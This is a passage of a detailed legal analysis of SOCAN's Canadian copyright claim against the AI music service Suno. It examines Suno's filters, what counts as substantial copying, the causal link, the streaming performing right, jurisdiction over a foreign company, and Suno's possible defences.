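Even if Suno's account is accurate, removing names would do little about a prompt like the one SOCAN describes for "Both Sides Now", because the lyrics identify the song without any mention of Mitchell. Vohra and colleagues draw the same conclusion from ACE-Step, where the lyrics alone gave the model some information about the artist.

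Suno's screening of uploads and lyrics is more relevant. Suno works with suppliers including Audible Magic, which identifies recordings from their sound, and Musixmatch, which runs a large database of lyrics. Good screening should catch someone who pastes in the words of a famous song or uploads the recording, but these checks apply to what the user puts in. Shulman does not describe any check that compares the melody of a finished track with existing songs. Such a check would catch a copied tune whatever its source.

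It is also unclear when each filter began to operate. Shulman writes that Suno has "never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted songs", but Suno could have had that rule before it had filters to detect violations. The creation dates of the 150 tracks would help to test SOCAN's allegation that the guardrails are inadequate, because only tracks made after the filters were introduced would show that they failed. Earlier tracks would show only that Suno lacked filters at the time.

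Suno has not published how often its filters catch or miss attempts to copy songs, and no independent measurement of their success rate is publicly known. At Suno's scale, even a very good filter would let some copies through. SOCAN estimates that Suno generates seven million tracks a day. If one in a thousand started from the words or audio of a known song, that would be 7,000 tracks a day, and a filter that stopped 99% of them would still miss 70.

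Suno's other measures apply after a track is generated. It said in August that it would add watermarks and audio fingerprints, which help other platforms recognise a track as Suno's but do not show whether it copies an existing song. Since 3 September it has capped downloads at 20 a month on the Pro plan, 60 on the Premier plan and seven in total for free users, according to Music Business Worldwide. The caps make it harder to flood Spotify with Suno tracks but do not affect streaming on Suno itself, the focus of SOCAN's claim.

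### The v6 models

*Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) announced three new Suno models on 9 September: v6, the main model for paying subscribers; v6-wild, a less predictable version also for paying subscribers; and v6-mini, a faster version for everyone. Constantin reports that Suno agreed to retire its earlier models when it settled with Warner in November 2025.

Suno's announcement names its music industry partners but does not list the training data. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that it does not replace an independent audit. In a new American lawsuit, Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

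Licensed training data would not in itself prevent memorisation, because the network learns from licensed and unlicensed songs in the same way. Memorisation could even increase if v6 were trained on a smaller catalogue, since one earlier study that Modrzejewski and colleagues cite found more of it in audio models with smaller training sets. But a model cannot memorise songs that are not in its training data, so training only on licensed songs would limit which compositions it could reproduce. Leaving out a record company's recordings might not keep its songs out of the training data, since covers could remain.

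The new models also give users more ways to add their own music. They accept audio, images and video as well as text, and can combine parts of several songs or build a beat around a sampled guitar riff. Each audio feature is another way an existing melody could enter a track, so Suno will depend more heavily on its upload screening. Suno has not published tests of how often v6 reproduces existing songs.

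## When is a generated track a copy of a song in Canadian law?

Canada's Copyright Act gives the owner of a musical work the sole right to perform it, or "any substantial part thereof", in public (Crowne and Tiwana, 2014, *Supreme Court of Canada rules on substantial copying*). For each of the 150 tracks, SOCAN therefore has to show that copyright protects the original song, that the track contains all or a substantial part of it, and that the track derives from the song rather than resembling it by chance. Canadian courts developed these requirements in disputes between human creators.

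Copyright protection should be the easiest point for SOCAN to prove. A song is protected if its writer used skill and judgment to create it, and copyright lasts for 70 years after the writer's death. The songs SOCAN has publicised are all recent enough to still be protected. Suno could still question who owns the rights in a particular song.

### What counts as a substantial part

The leading authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cinar Corp. v. Robinson* (2013). Claude Robinson spent years designing a children's television series about a bearded, bespectacled castaway on a tropical island. The production company Cinar saw his material in the 1980s and later co-produced a similar series. The court ruled for Robinson, although Cinar and its partners pointed out that their hero's companions were mostly human, while many of Robinson's were animals, and that they had added a band of pirates.

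The Supreme Court of Canada has held that a substantial part of a work is one that represents a substantial portion of the author's skill and judgment. Judges consider the quality of what was taken more than the quantity, so a short passage can be enough. *Out of Tune* (Craig and Laroche, 2014) cites a 1934 English case about a newsreel that included about 20 seconds of the four-minute march "Colonel Bogey". The excerpt was a twelfth of the piece, but it contained the main tune, and the court found infringement. An Ontario court followed the same reasoning that year in a case brought by the Canadian Performing Right Society, a predecessor of SOCAN. It found that the part played was substantial because it was recognisable and someone had recognised it.

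The Supreme Court of Canada refused to apply Cinar's proposed method to Robinson's work. Under that method, the judge would identify the work's original elements, discard everything unprotected and compare only what was left. The Court left open whether the method might suit other works, such as computer programs. Breaking a work into pieces can make each piece look trivial, so judges have to consider the combined effect of everything copied. In a song, the way a rhythm, a leap in the tune and a change of chord fit together over a whole chorus can be one writer's work even if each element is commonplace.

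The court also assessed whether the copied part was substantial in relation to Robinson's work, not Cinar's. If a Suno track copies a famous chorus, adding new verses does not make the chorus a less substantial part of the original song. A disguised copy can infringe too, since the Act covers "any colourable imitation". But a track so different from the song that it is a new and original work does not infringe.

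These rules leave much to the trial judge. *Generative AI and Copyright (Canada)* (Macek, Lafontaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have avoided defining "substantial part", and whether a part is substantial depends heavily on the facts of each case. The judge's decision is also hard to overturn, because an appeal court generally steps in only for a legal error or an obvious factual mistake that affected the result.

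### What anyone may use

Copyright protects the way a writer expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, so anyone may write a song about falling in love. Craig and Laroche explain that nobody can own a genre, a verse-chorus structure, a common chord progression, a scale, a metre or a customary refrain. However, a songwriter can own an original combination of these elements.

The record companies suing Suno in the United States gave it the words of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a style description that included "12 bar blues", according to Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*. The 12-bar blues is a stock chord progression, so matching chords would be very weak evidence of copying. The companies instead point to the generated track's rhythm and the shape of its melody.

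Features outside the composition, such as the singer's voice and the production, can strongly affect how similar two songs seem to an ordinary listener, according to the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. Craig and Laroche cite research suggesting that two melodies sound more alike when played on the same instrument. A Suno track that imitates the sound of the Rascal Flatts recording may therefore seem more similar to "Life is a Highway" than its notes are, while a K-pop arrangement may make an identical melody harder to recognize.

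For the same reason, Craig and Laroche criticise the idea that a part is substantial if an ordinary listener would recognise it. Listeners may recognise a riff or chord pattern that the songwriter does not own, and may miss original material copied under a new arrangement. The court in *Cinar* addressed the second problem by allowing expert evidence. Its example was two classical pieces that sound different to an untrained ear because the instruments or tempo have changed, although a trained musician can hear the same arrangement of notes.

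### The causal link

Because independent creation does not infringe, SOCAN has to prove where each track's resemblance came from.

Canadian courts took this requirement from a 1963 English case, *Francis Day & Hunter Ltd v Bron*, which compared "In a Little Spanish Town" with a later song called "Why". The songs had different time signatures, but one of the appeal judges heard a "noticeable similarity" at once. The owners of the older song still lost because they had not proved that the composer of "Why" copied it. Direct evidence of copying is rare, according to a York University commentary on the case, so judges usually have to infer that copying took place. A melody shared by two songs is less likely to be a coincidence if it is distinctive.

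A track can copy a song indirectly, so a tune that Suno's model learned from an amateur cover can still count. According to the Intellectual Property Institute of Canada (IPIC), the Federal Court also considered similarity and then access in a dispute over jewellery made from wax seals.

A plaintiff who cannot prove access may lose. In *Gondos v. Hardy*, a 1982 Ontario case, the plaintiff said the defendant had heard his composition at a hotel and copied it. The judge found that the defendant had been elsewhere and dismissed the claim. According to Craig and Laroche, the court also rejected the approach of some American cases, which let a judge infer access from striking similarity alone. SOCAN would therefore take a risk by relying only on matching notes. Its allegation about training would, if proved, show access, and Suno's admissions in the American case give that allegation some support.

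The American record companies instead use similar outputs as evidence of training. According to Crowell & Moring, Suno says the companies have disavowed any claim that the outputs themselves infringe.

In the English case, Lord Justice Diplock listed evidence that can establish a link between two songs, including how well the second composer knew the first song, how memorable it is, how likely a coincidence would be, what else influenced the composer and how convincing the composer's testimony is. A model cannot testify, so records of its training and of the user's input would have to replace that testimony. Canadian law does not require AI developers to disclose their training data, as Macek and colleagues note, so SOCAN has to seek it through discovery. In a consultation that closed in January 2024, the federal government asked what makes it hard to determine whether an AI system accessed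 or copied a particular work, according to Bereskin & Parr's *Last Call*.

Craig and Laroche explain that infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so Suno could be liable even if nobody meant to copy the song. Canadian law is less settled on whether a person can infringe by unconsciously copying a tune they have heard, partly because it is hard to prove that someone heard a tune they have since forgotten. A model's training records could avoid that difficulty by showing whether it was trained on the song.

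### Two songs before an Ontario judge

In *Drynan v. Rostad* (1994), an Ontario judge applied these rules to music. Sipio's *1994 Carswell Ont. 2217 (Ont. Gen. Div.)* reproduces the judgment with a short comment. James Drynan wrote a song for a couple's 35th wedding anniversary party in 1989, where the entertainer Wayne Rostad also performed. About nine months later, Rostad wrote the theme for his television series, and Drynan said the theme was his song.

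Drynan's expert, a musicologist, received two unmarked cassettes and asked not to be told whose song was on which. He found that the refrains had the same key, metre, length and chords, and that 31 of the 38 notes in Drynan's refrain appeared in Rostad's. Rostad's expert replied that both songs used a cliché of country music, and gave examples of other songs with the same short pattern of notes. The judge listened to a tape of those songs and found that they sounded clearly different from one another, and that only the two songs in dispute sounded alike.

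The judge accepted that two country musicians could independently write similar songs, but concluded that Rostad had consciously copied Drynan's. Rostad had been at the party, where the song was played several times, and he remembered a great deal about the day but not the song or its writer. The judge awarded Drynan C$6,000, the limit in the Small Claims Court. The decision does not bind the Federal Court, but it shows that judges may rely on their own listening as well as on experts, and that a defence based on musical clichés needs examples that sound like the songs in dispute.

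### "Both Sides Now", step by step

If SOCAN proves that the user entered only Joni Mitchell's lyrics, the elements of the track divide as follows.

| Element | Who or what supplied it | Is it part of the protected song? |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The user | Yes |
| Melody | Suno's system | Yes |
| Harmony | Suno's system | Yes, as part of the whole, though common progressions are free to use |
| Voice, instruments and production | Suno's system | No |

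**The song.** Mitchell is still alive, so the song is under copyright.

To decide whether the track copies a substantial part of the song, the court would compare the finished track with the whole song. If the words, melody and harmony are all virtually identical, the track contains far more than a substantial part. Even one matching chorus could be enough. It doesn't matter at this step whether the user supplied the words, because the track contains them either way.

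**The causal link.** The words plainly came from Mitchell's song, since the user typed them in. For the melody, SOCAN can point to the song's fame, the many recordings of it and Suno's admissions about training. Suno might answer that the same words tend to produce similar tunes, which is partly true. Drynan's expert testified that lyrics influence the general shape of a melody because the stresses in the words have to fall in suitable places. That could explain a similar outline, but an exact match is harder to explain the longer it lasts.

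If the lyrics left a composer only two plausible choices for each note, ten notes in a row would match the original by chance about once in 1,000 attempts, and 30 notes about once in a billion. Real composers follow habits, so coincidences are more common than this, but chance is still a poor explanation for a match that lasts a whole song.

On these facts, the track would very probably be a copy. The court would still have to decide whether streaming it infringed the performing right and whether Suno or the user would be liable.

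### Changing the facts

If the track set Mitchell's complete lyrics to an entirely new melody, SOCAN would still have a strong argument, because the words are a large part of what Mitchell created and the Act defines a musical work as music "with or without words", as Mondaq's *Blurred Lines* notes. But the melody would no longer support the claim, and the user would have supplied everything that was copied.

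A track that kept the melody but translated the words, much as SOCAN alleges of "Sk8er Boi", would probably still infringe. The melody can be a substantial part of a song by itself, and the Act also gives the copyright owner control over translations. Even unrelated words would not make a copied melody new; Drynan and Rostad's songs also had different lyrics.

A generated track would not infringe the copyright in "Both Sides Now" if it were a wistful folk song about clouds and lost illusions with its own words and melody. The model might have learned to write such a song partly from "Both Sides Now", which would provide a causal link, but the two would share only a mood and a subject. This part of Canadian copyright law is therefore little help to songwriters who object to Suno imitating their style.

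The difficult cases lie in between. A track might follow Mitchell's melody for one line and then depart from it, or keep its rhythm and general shape while changing many of the notes. The court would have to decide whether what the track kept was a substantial part of her work, and judges could reasonably disagree.

### What experts would contest

The musicologists would probably argue first about the transcriptions, including whether to put both songs in the same key before comparing them. Suno's expert would also look for older songs that share the matching phrases, because a match on a phrase already common when Mitchell used it would be weak evidence of copying.

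How the judge listens to the songs could also matter. Craig and Laroche describe research suggesting that someone who starts from the plaintiff's work tends to compare the defendant's work to it, and that proof of copying makes the similarities seem more substantial. These biases generally favour the plaintiff. Suno could ask the judge to listen to other songs in the same style for comparison, but it would need to choose them better than Rostad's expert did.

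The evidence is likely to be weaker for tracks other than the 150 listed, which SOCAN presents as close replicas. Suno does not always follow a melody closely, even when given a recording. In UBC Allard School of Law's *So I Wrote A Song About Copyright…* (2025), a songwriter who repeatedly uploaded a demo never got exactly the same melody back. Looser versions would make it easier to dispute whether the copied part was substantial.

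They would also leave more room for coincidence. Among millions of tracks a day, ten-note matches would turn up by chance all the time, so finding one would prove little. If a song was little known, SOCAN also could not rely on its fame to show that it was in the training data.

The trial in *Cinar* took 83 days and involved more than 40 witnesses to decide whether one television series had copied another. With 150 tracks in dispute, a full contest over every pair of songs could take years, so the parties may have to agree on the clearest matches or choose a few tracks to test first.

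## Does streaming such a track in Canada infringe the performing right?

If a Suno track copies a substantial part of a song, streaming it from a public page to listeners in Canada very probably uses the performing right. The Supreme Court of Canada has ruled three times since 2012 on how that right applies to online music, each time in a case involving SOCAN. The law is much less clear about a track that only its maker hears. Suno's location in Massachusetts also raises the question of which streams Canadian law covers.

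### The wording of the Act

Section 3(1)(f) of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) gives the owner of a musical work the sole right "to communicate the work to the public by telecommunication". The Act defines telecommunication to include any transmission of sound by wire, radio or another electromagnetic system, so an internet stream qualifies. The owner also has the sole right to authorize others to communicate the work.

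Under section 2.4(1.1), which Parliament added in 2012, communicating a work to the public includes making it available so that people can reach it "from a place and at a time individually chosen" by them. That describes on-demand services. Unlike radio listeners, visitors to Suno's Explore page choose which track to play and when.

The Act has no general definition of "the public", but under section 2.4(1)(a), people who live in the same apartment building or stay in the same hotel are part of the public, even if a transmission is meant only for them. A fairly small audience can therefore be enough. Under section 2.4(1)(b), a person who only provides the means for someone else's communication does not communicate the work. Whether Suno can use that rule is a matter for its defence.

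Unlike the opening words of section 3(1), paragraph (f) does not mention substantial parts, so Suno could argue that the paragraph does not cover streaming only part of a song. This argument looks weak because the Supreme Court treats communication to the public as a form of performance, and the opening words cover performing a substantial part of a work.

### Why a download is different

On 12 July 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada decided two of SOCAN's disputes over online music. In one of them, *Entertainment Software Association v. Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers* (2012), the music was inside video games. The publishers had already paid to reproduce it when they made the games. SOCAN wanted another royalty when a customer downloaded a game, arguing that the download communicated the music to the public.

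The Court rejected this by five votes to four. The majority saw no practical difference between buying a game in a shop, receiving it by post and downloading an identical copy. It described the internet as "a technological taxi" that delivers a lasting copy to the customer. Charging a second fee because the copy came over the internet would breach the principle of technological neutrality, under which the Act should apply equally to older and newer media.

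The majority also relied on history. The communication right began as a right over radio broadcasts. The majority concluded that when Parliament replaced "radio communication" with "telecommunication" in 1988, it meant to cover new ways of transmitting a performance, such as cable, and did not mean to turn the delivery of a copy into a performance. The four dissenting judges thought the ordinary meaning of "communicate" was wide enough to include a download, and that songwriters should have both rights when a single transmission involves both.

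The majority's view limits SOCAN's case against Suno. A Canadian who downloads a Suno version of "Both Sides Now" receives a copy, which falls outside the right SOCAN is suing on. The same reasoning makes it harder for SOCAN to object to Suno helping users move tracks to Spotify, because the transfer delivers a file and the performance happens later, when Spotify streams the track. SOCAN would probably have to argue that Suno authorized that performance.

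### How a stream to one person can be public

The Supreme Court of Canada decided a case about streaming the same day, *Rogers Communications Inc. v. Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers* (2012). Telephone and cable companies with online music services argued that an on-demand stream is private because it goes to a single customer, at that customer's request, and so never reaches "the public".

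A precedent supported their position. In *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers had sued the Law Society, whose Toronto library faxed court judgments and other material to lawyers who asked for them. The Supreme Court held that faxing one copy to one person was not a communication to the public, but added that repeatedly faxing the same work to many different people might be.

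In *Rogers*, the Court relied on that qualification. Justice Rothstein, writing for the majority, gave the example of someone who sends a protected work to 100 randomly chosen people. On the companies' argument, one email to all 100 would be a communication to the public, but 100 separate emails would not, although the sender had done essentially the same thing. Justice Rothstein thought copyright should not depend on such technicalities. A court has to consider the whole pattern of transmissions, and it does not matter whether people receive the work at different times, in different places or at their own request.

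The pattern was obvious from the companies' business model. They offered a catalogue to anyone willing to pay and hoped to sell each song as many times as possible, and how often they transmitted a song depended only on its popularity. The Court concluded that their customers were the public, not a narrow group "such as a family or a circle of friends". Under the two rulings, according to the law firm Smart & Biggar, online services owed performance royalties for streams but not for downloads.

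The companies also cited *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an American appeal court decision about a cable company's remote video recorder. The recorder played each customer's own recording back to that customer alone. The American court held that this was not a public performance, because only that customer could receive the transmission. Canada's Supreme Court found the decision unhelpful because the Canadian Act refers to communicating a *work* to the public, so the relevant audience is the audience for the work. This difference could matter a great deal for Suno, because its service can send the same song to many people in the form of different tracks.

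### What the 2022 ruling added

According to Canadian Lawyer, Parliament passed section 2.4(1.1) a few days before the 2012 rulings, but it was not yet in force when the cases were decided. Once it took effect, SOCAN argued that making a song available online was a separate act for which a service owed a royalty, even if the customer later paid for a download or a stream. The Copyright Board agreed, but the Federal Court of Appeal overturned its decision.

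In *Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada v. Entertainment Software Association*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2022) also ruled against SOCAN. It held that offering a song for streaming and then streaming it are parts of "one continuous act", for which the service owes one royalty. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2022), Justice Rowe wrote for a majority of seven, and Justice Karakatsanis agreed with the result but disagreed about how closely courts should review the Copyright Board's decisions.

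The majority reasoned that the Act gives authors only three basic rights in a work: to reproduce it, perform it and publish it for the first time. Cadogan, in *Royalties in Online Copyright Content*, explains that making a work available is not a fourth right. An on-demand stream uses the performing right, and a download uses the reproduction right. This division applies only to the transmission, not to the copy that a streaming service keeps on its server.

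SOCAN lost its claim to the extra royalty, but the ruling helps it against Suno. The continuous act begins when a service makes a song available, so an infringement can begin before anyone listens. Veregin and Clark (2022), in *Supreme Court of Canada Recognizes ‘Making Available’ Right*, point out that an owner can therefore stop an unauthorized offer to stream a song even if nobody accepts it. Barry Sookman, in *Supreme Court of Canada confirms all acts of making available* (2022), similarly reads the ruling to mean that both the unauthorized posting of a work and any later streaming or downloading infringe.

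If a public Suno track copies a song, SOCAN would not need to prove that any Canadian had played it. The number of plays could still affect how much money is at stake. SOCAN could not claim separate payments for Suno posting the track and for people streaming it.

### A track on the Explore page

SOCAN's case is strongest for tracks on the Explore page. If a visitor in Toronto finds the Suno version of "Life is a Highway" there and plays it, Suno's service transmits the track on demand, as it would for anyone else with an internet connection. If the track contains a substantial part of Tom Cochrane's song, these facts are very close to those in *Rogers*.

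Suno could point out that the companies in *Rogers* stocked songs they knew by name, while Suno hosts tracks that its users requested. It could also say that it never meant to offer Cochrane's song. The Court in *Rogers* quoted the legal scholar David Vaver's statement that content is communicated to the public if someone "intentionally" makes it available to anyone who wants it. On the natural reading, this requires an intent to make the track available to the public, not an intent to copy the song. Suno's better argument may be that the user communicates the track and Suno only hosts it.

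Letting visitors listen for free also makes no difference. The companies in *Rogers* charged for music, which the Court mentioned as evidence that they expected many transmissions of each song, and a free public page invites at least as many.

SOCAN's choice of public tracks therefore removes an issue that could otherwise take up much of the trial. Its litigation page describes them as outputs that Suno "has made available and streamed", wording similar to that of section 2.4(1.1). But if most of Suno's output stays in private accounts, a ruling on 150 public tracks might leave the status of that private output undecided.

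### A track shared by link

If a track does not appear on the Explore page and a user shares it by link, whether streaming it infringes the performing right depends on who receives the link. Suppose a user makes a birthday song to the tune of "Sk8er Boi" and sends the link to ten relatives. Each of them can stream it whenever they like, but SOCAN would probably lose because they are the kind of family group that the Court distinguished from the public in *Rogers*.

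If the same person posts the link on a social media page with 50,000 followers, the followers are the public, even if the track is missing from Suno's search results.

A link sent to 300 employees or the members of an online fan club is harder to classify. The Court in *Rogers* repeated an earlier definition of the public as a group larger than one person but "not necessarily the whole public at large". It did not say how large the group must be or how well its members can know each other. The apartment-building example in the Act suggests that the relationship matters more than the number, since even a few neighbours may be strangers. On that approach, 300 employees are more likely to be the public than 30 cousins at a family reunion.

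A link also usually works for anyone who has it, so SOCAN could argue that the track is available to the public as soon as the link exists. But section 2.4(1.1) requires that the track be available in a way that "allows a member of the public to have access", and a long, random address that nobody has published hardly does that. A court would more sensibly look at where the user posted the link and how many people opened it. Suno's server logs may show how many people listened, but probably not whether they were the user's friends.

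### A track that only its maker hears

The hardest case is a track that a user generates, plays and never shares. If Suno sends the track only to that user, the natural starting point is the law library's fax, which was not a communication to the public. Playing the track repeatedly would not change this, because the Court's rule about repeated transmissions requires different recipients.

SOCAN could reply that the court should consider Suno's users together. If 1,000 people pasted in the words of "Both Sides Now" and each privately received a track with Joni Mitchell's melody, the tracks might have different singers, tempos and instruments, but they would all contain the same musical work. Under the reasoning in *Rogers*, the court would look at the audience for the work, and 1,000 strangers would have received it from the same service, as they do when an ordinary streaming service sends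 them all the same file.

Such numbers are conceivable at Suno's scale. SOCAN estimates that Suno generates seven million tracks a day. If one in a million were a private copy of "Both Sides Now", about 2,500 would appear in a year. The true rate is unknown and might be far lower. To prove the rate, SOCAN would need records from private accounts, and someone would have to compare the tracks with the song.

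Suno also resembles the companies in *Rogers* more than the law library because its system responds automatically to almost anyone. The library's staff considered each request and could refuse it, so they controlled access to the works. Suno might argue that its filters do the librarians' job, but a filter that let 1,000 copies through would have controlled access poorly.

Suno has a substantial answer, though. The companies in *Rogers* offered a catalogue of songs and wanted to transmit each one as often as possible, so the Court found it "hardly possible" to maintain that they did not intend to send the same work again. Suno, by contrast, advertises new songs and says its filters are meant to prevent copies of old ones. Its business does not depend on repeatedly sending users an existing song such as "Both Sides Now". If private copies are rare accidents, they are hard to see as a single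 pattern of communication to the public.

Technological neutrality could help Suno as well. A musician who records a cover of "Both Sides Now" for one client and mails it has copied the song but not performed it in public. Suno can argue that generating a track for one user is the modern equivalent. SOCAN would answer that Suno's users normally stream their tracks, and that a company serving millions is not much like a musician with one client.

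No Canadian court appears to have decided whether separate AI-generated tracks can be added together in this way. Under the existing cases, one private copy probably does not infringe the performing right, but a large and predictable series of private copies of the same song might. Even a private copy could infringe the reproduction right if it was made in Canada, though the holder of that right would have to sue.

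### Is the platform itself a catalogue?

SOCAN's broadest allegation, that Suno infringes simply by offering its platform to Canadians, depends on a similar argument. Section 2.4(1.1) covers making a work available, not offering a tool that could produce one, and there is no track to stream until someone enters a prompt.

SOCAN would need to show that Suno's model works more like a jukebox. If typing the lyrics produced Mitchell's melody nearly every time, a user in Canada could use them to request the song at a place and time of their choosing. The Supreme Court's emphasis in 2012 on substance over technical form would support treating this as on-demand access. The comparison would be much weaker if the melody came back only once in 50 attempts, or only after a user had uploaded the original recording.

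The answer might therefore differ from song to song. Even if the model reproduced "Both Sides Now" in a test, that would be weak evidence about the thousands of less famous songs in SOCAN's repertoire, which it may be unable to reproduce. SOCAN does not need this argument for the 150 public tracks, because they existed and were available to listeners regardless of what the model could generate on request.

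### When a stream comes from another country

Canadian copyright law generally applies only within Canada, so a court has to decide whether a stream from an American company to a listener in Toronto happens in the United States, in Canada or in both.

The Supreme Court dealt with this in *SOCAN v. Canadian Association of Internet Providers* (2004), which arose from SOCAN's attempt to collect royalties from internet providers for music that reached Canadians online. The Copyright Board had decided that an internet communication occurs in Canada only if it starts from a server in Canada. Under that rule, a company could have avoided Canadian royalties just by putting its server outside Canada.

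The Supreme Court replaced it with a broader test. The Act applies to an international transmission if it has a real and substantial connection to Canada. Justice Binnie wrote for the majority that a communication between Canada and another country "is both here and there", and that where people receive it can matter as much as where it comes from. He named four connecting factors, whose weight varies with the facts. They apply to a stream from Suno to a Canadian listener as follows.

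| Factor | The Suno stream | Connection to Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Content provider | Suno is in Massachusetts; the user who made the track could be anywhere | Weak, unless the user is in Canada |
| Host server | Suno's public statements about the case do not give its location | Unknown |
| Intermediaries | A Canadian internet provider normally carries the last part of the transmission | Some, though an ordinary carrier adds little |
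| End user | The listener is in Canada | Strong |

SOCAN says Suno launched in Canada in 2023. If Suno also accepts paying subscribers there, it has a stronger connection to Canada than a foreign website that Canadians happen to find. A court would very probably conclude that the Act covers streams to Canadian listeners even if all of Suno's servers are in the United States.

Justice LeBel disagreed with the majority on this point in 2004. He preferred the server rule, partly because a test that depends on the listener could encourage companies to monitor what people do online. The majority accepted that two countries might regulate the same transmission, and suggested that governments could deal with the overlap through international agreements. Suno therefore could not avoid Canadian law merely by showing that American law also applied to the stream.

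The test also limits SOCAN's claim, which extends to streams in other countries. A stream from Massachusetts to a listener in Paris has no obvious connection to Canada, even if the song is Canadian. A track made by a user in Montreal would have some connection, but the transmission would still begin and end abroad. The court may have to separate Canadian streams from the rest before calculating what Suno owes.

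The Supreme Court has not directly settled how the test applies to a track that sits on a foreign server and that no Canadian has played. Under the 2022 ruling, making a track available can infringe even if nobody listens, but such a track has no Canadian end user, which was the strongest connection in the table. SOCAN could argue that Suno invited Canadians to listen and that this is enough. SOCAN could also avoid the problem by finding a Canadian stream of each track, which Suno's records should make possible.

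### Can a Canadian court hear the case?

Whether the Act covers a stream is a separate question from whether the Federal Court has authority over Suno as a foreign company. The two are easy to confuse because judges use the phrase "real and substantial connection" for both. For the court to have authority, the dispute or the defendant must have that connection to Canada. Suno could challenge the court's authority before the court considers any of the songs, but a company that files a full defence without objecting usually accepts that authority.

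In *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), the Supreme Court listed facts that ordinarily justify hearing a civil claim against a defendant from outside the province, including that the defendant does business in the province or committed the alleged wrong there. It cautioned that having a website people in the province can open does not by itself count as doing business there.

An Ontario judge applied this approach to an AI company in November 2025. The publishers of the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and other Canadian news outlets had sued OpenAI in the province's Superior Court, alleging that it copied their articles to train its models. OpenAI argued that the dispute belonged in the United States, where it is based. The judge ruled that the court could hear the suit because there was a good arguable case that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario, although it operated from abroad. She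 did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright, or whether the Canadian Act covered training done outside Canada.

The ruling does not bind the Federal Court, but SOCAN could rely on its reasoning, since Suno also sells an online service from the United States. SOCAN's position is in some ways easier than the publishers', because SOCAN complains about streams that reach listeners in Canada, while the publishers complain mainly about training, which may have happened entirely outside Canada.

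The Federal Court has ruled both ways. In *Desjean v. Intermix Media* (2006), it declined to hear a Canadian's claim against an American company over unwanted advertising software bundled with a free download. The company had no office or servers in Canada. In *Davydiuk v. Internet Archive Canada* (2014), the court allowed a copyright claim to proceed against the Internet Archive, a San Francisco organisation that keeps copies of old web pages, because people in Canada could request and receive the disputed material. *Davydiuk* is the closer comparison because it also concerned the delivery of copyrighted works from American servers to users in Canada.

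If Suno objected and lost, it could still argue at trial that particular streams fall outside the Act. If Suno won, SOCAN would probably have to sue in the United States, where courts would not ordinarily treat a stream to Toronto as an infringement of American copyright merely because the song is also protected in the United States. The parties could then dispute whether the transmission from Massachusetts counted as an American performance, or whether the American court should apply Canadian law.

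## What can Suno argue in its defence?

Suno's only reported response has been to tell Mach that it was reviewing the claim. No defence or motion had been reported by early December 2026, so Suno is not known to have made any of the arguments available to it in Canada.

Suno's answer to the American record companies' lawsuit is the best guide to what it may plead in Canada. Suno lists thirteen defences, including fair use, an existing licence, gaps in the companies' ownership, misuse of copyright and delay, and several of the thirteen have Canadian counterparts. In another American case, Suno told a judge in August 2025 that independent musicians had offered no support for their claim that its outputs are infringing copies, according to Law360's *Justice et al v. Suno, Inc* (2025).

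Even if Suno never filed a defence, SOCAN would still have to prove its allegations. The Federal Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Voltage Holdings, LLC v. Doe #1* (2023), where a film company failed to get default judgment against internet subscribers who had filed nothing.

### Did the user do it?

Suno's most natural defence is that its users are responsible, because they write the prompts, paste in the lyrics and upload the audio, while Suno supplies a tool.

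A company can infringe the performing right directly, by performing a song in public without permission, or by authorizing somebody else's performance. SOCAN alleges that Suno itself makes the tracks available and streams them, which would be direct infringement. If SOCAN proves that, it does not need to show authorization, so Suno would first have to persuade the court that the user performed the song.

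The Supreme Court of Canada's law library case, *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), shows why this matters. DWW's *A leading Canadian IP case* explains that the library offered self-service photocopiers as well as the staff copying service that faxed out copies.

Library staff made the copies in the first service, so the library needed an exception to copyright. It won because the Supreme Court of Canada found that the copying was fair dealing for research. For the photocopiers, the issue was whether the library had authorized its patrons' copying, and the court held that it had not.

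Suno's service has features of both.

| | Self-service photocopier | Staff copying service | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work? | The patron | The lawyer who requests it | The user, if the user wants a known song at all |
| Where does the copied material come from? | The library's shelves, or whatever the patron brings | The library's shelves | The user's lyrics or audio, the model, or both |
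| Who makes the copy? | The patron | Library staff | Suno's system, automatically |
| What happens to it? | The patron keeps it | The lawyer keeps it | Suno stores it and may stream it to the public |

Suno can compare its service to a photocopier, since none of its employees reads a request or decides to fulfil it. The comparison works best when a user uploads a recording of "Sk8er Boi" and asks for a K-pop version. It works badly for "Both Sides Now" if SOCAN is right that the user supplied only the lyrics, because a photocopier would have reproduced only those lyrics, not Joni Mitchell's melody.

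However, SOCAN is suing over the performing right, so who streams a track matters more than who made it. The customers in *Rogers* also chose each song and started each stream, and the Supreme Court still treated the music services as the ones communicating with the public. Suno could reply that those services chose their own catalogues, while its users decide which tracks to publish. The Supreme Court's 2022 ruling gives this some support. In a passage the Federal Court of Appeal quotes, the person who posts a work "invites anyone with Internet access" to receive it. That description fits a user who made a track public.

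It also fits Suno, which runs the Explore page and invites people to search it. Under Canadian law, a user and a company can both be liable for the same stream.

Suno's terms weaken its position. Suno keeps ownership of what free users generate, and it assigns to paying subscribers its rights in any output "owned by Suno". Owning a track does not prove that Suno performed it, but Suno would have trouble claiming to own a track while arguing that the user alone was responsible for it. SOCAN has the better argument on public tracks generated from text alone. The Munich court also held Suno itself liable, although under German law.

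### If the user performed the song, did Suno authorize it?

SOCAN would need its second route for any track that the court decides the user performed. This could include tracks that users transfer to Spotify.

A company authorizes an infringement only if it sanctions, approves or countenances it. In *CCH*, the Supreme Court gave "countenance" its strongest meaning, which includes approving or encouraging an infringement but not merely tolerating it. A company does not authorize infringement just by supplying equipment that people could use to infringe. Courts presume that anyone who permits an activity permits it only so far as it is lawful.

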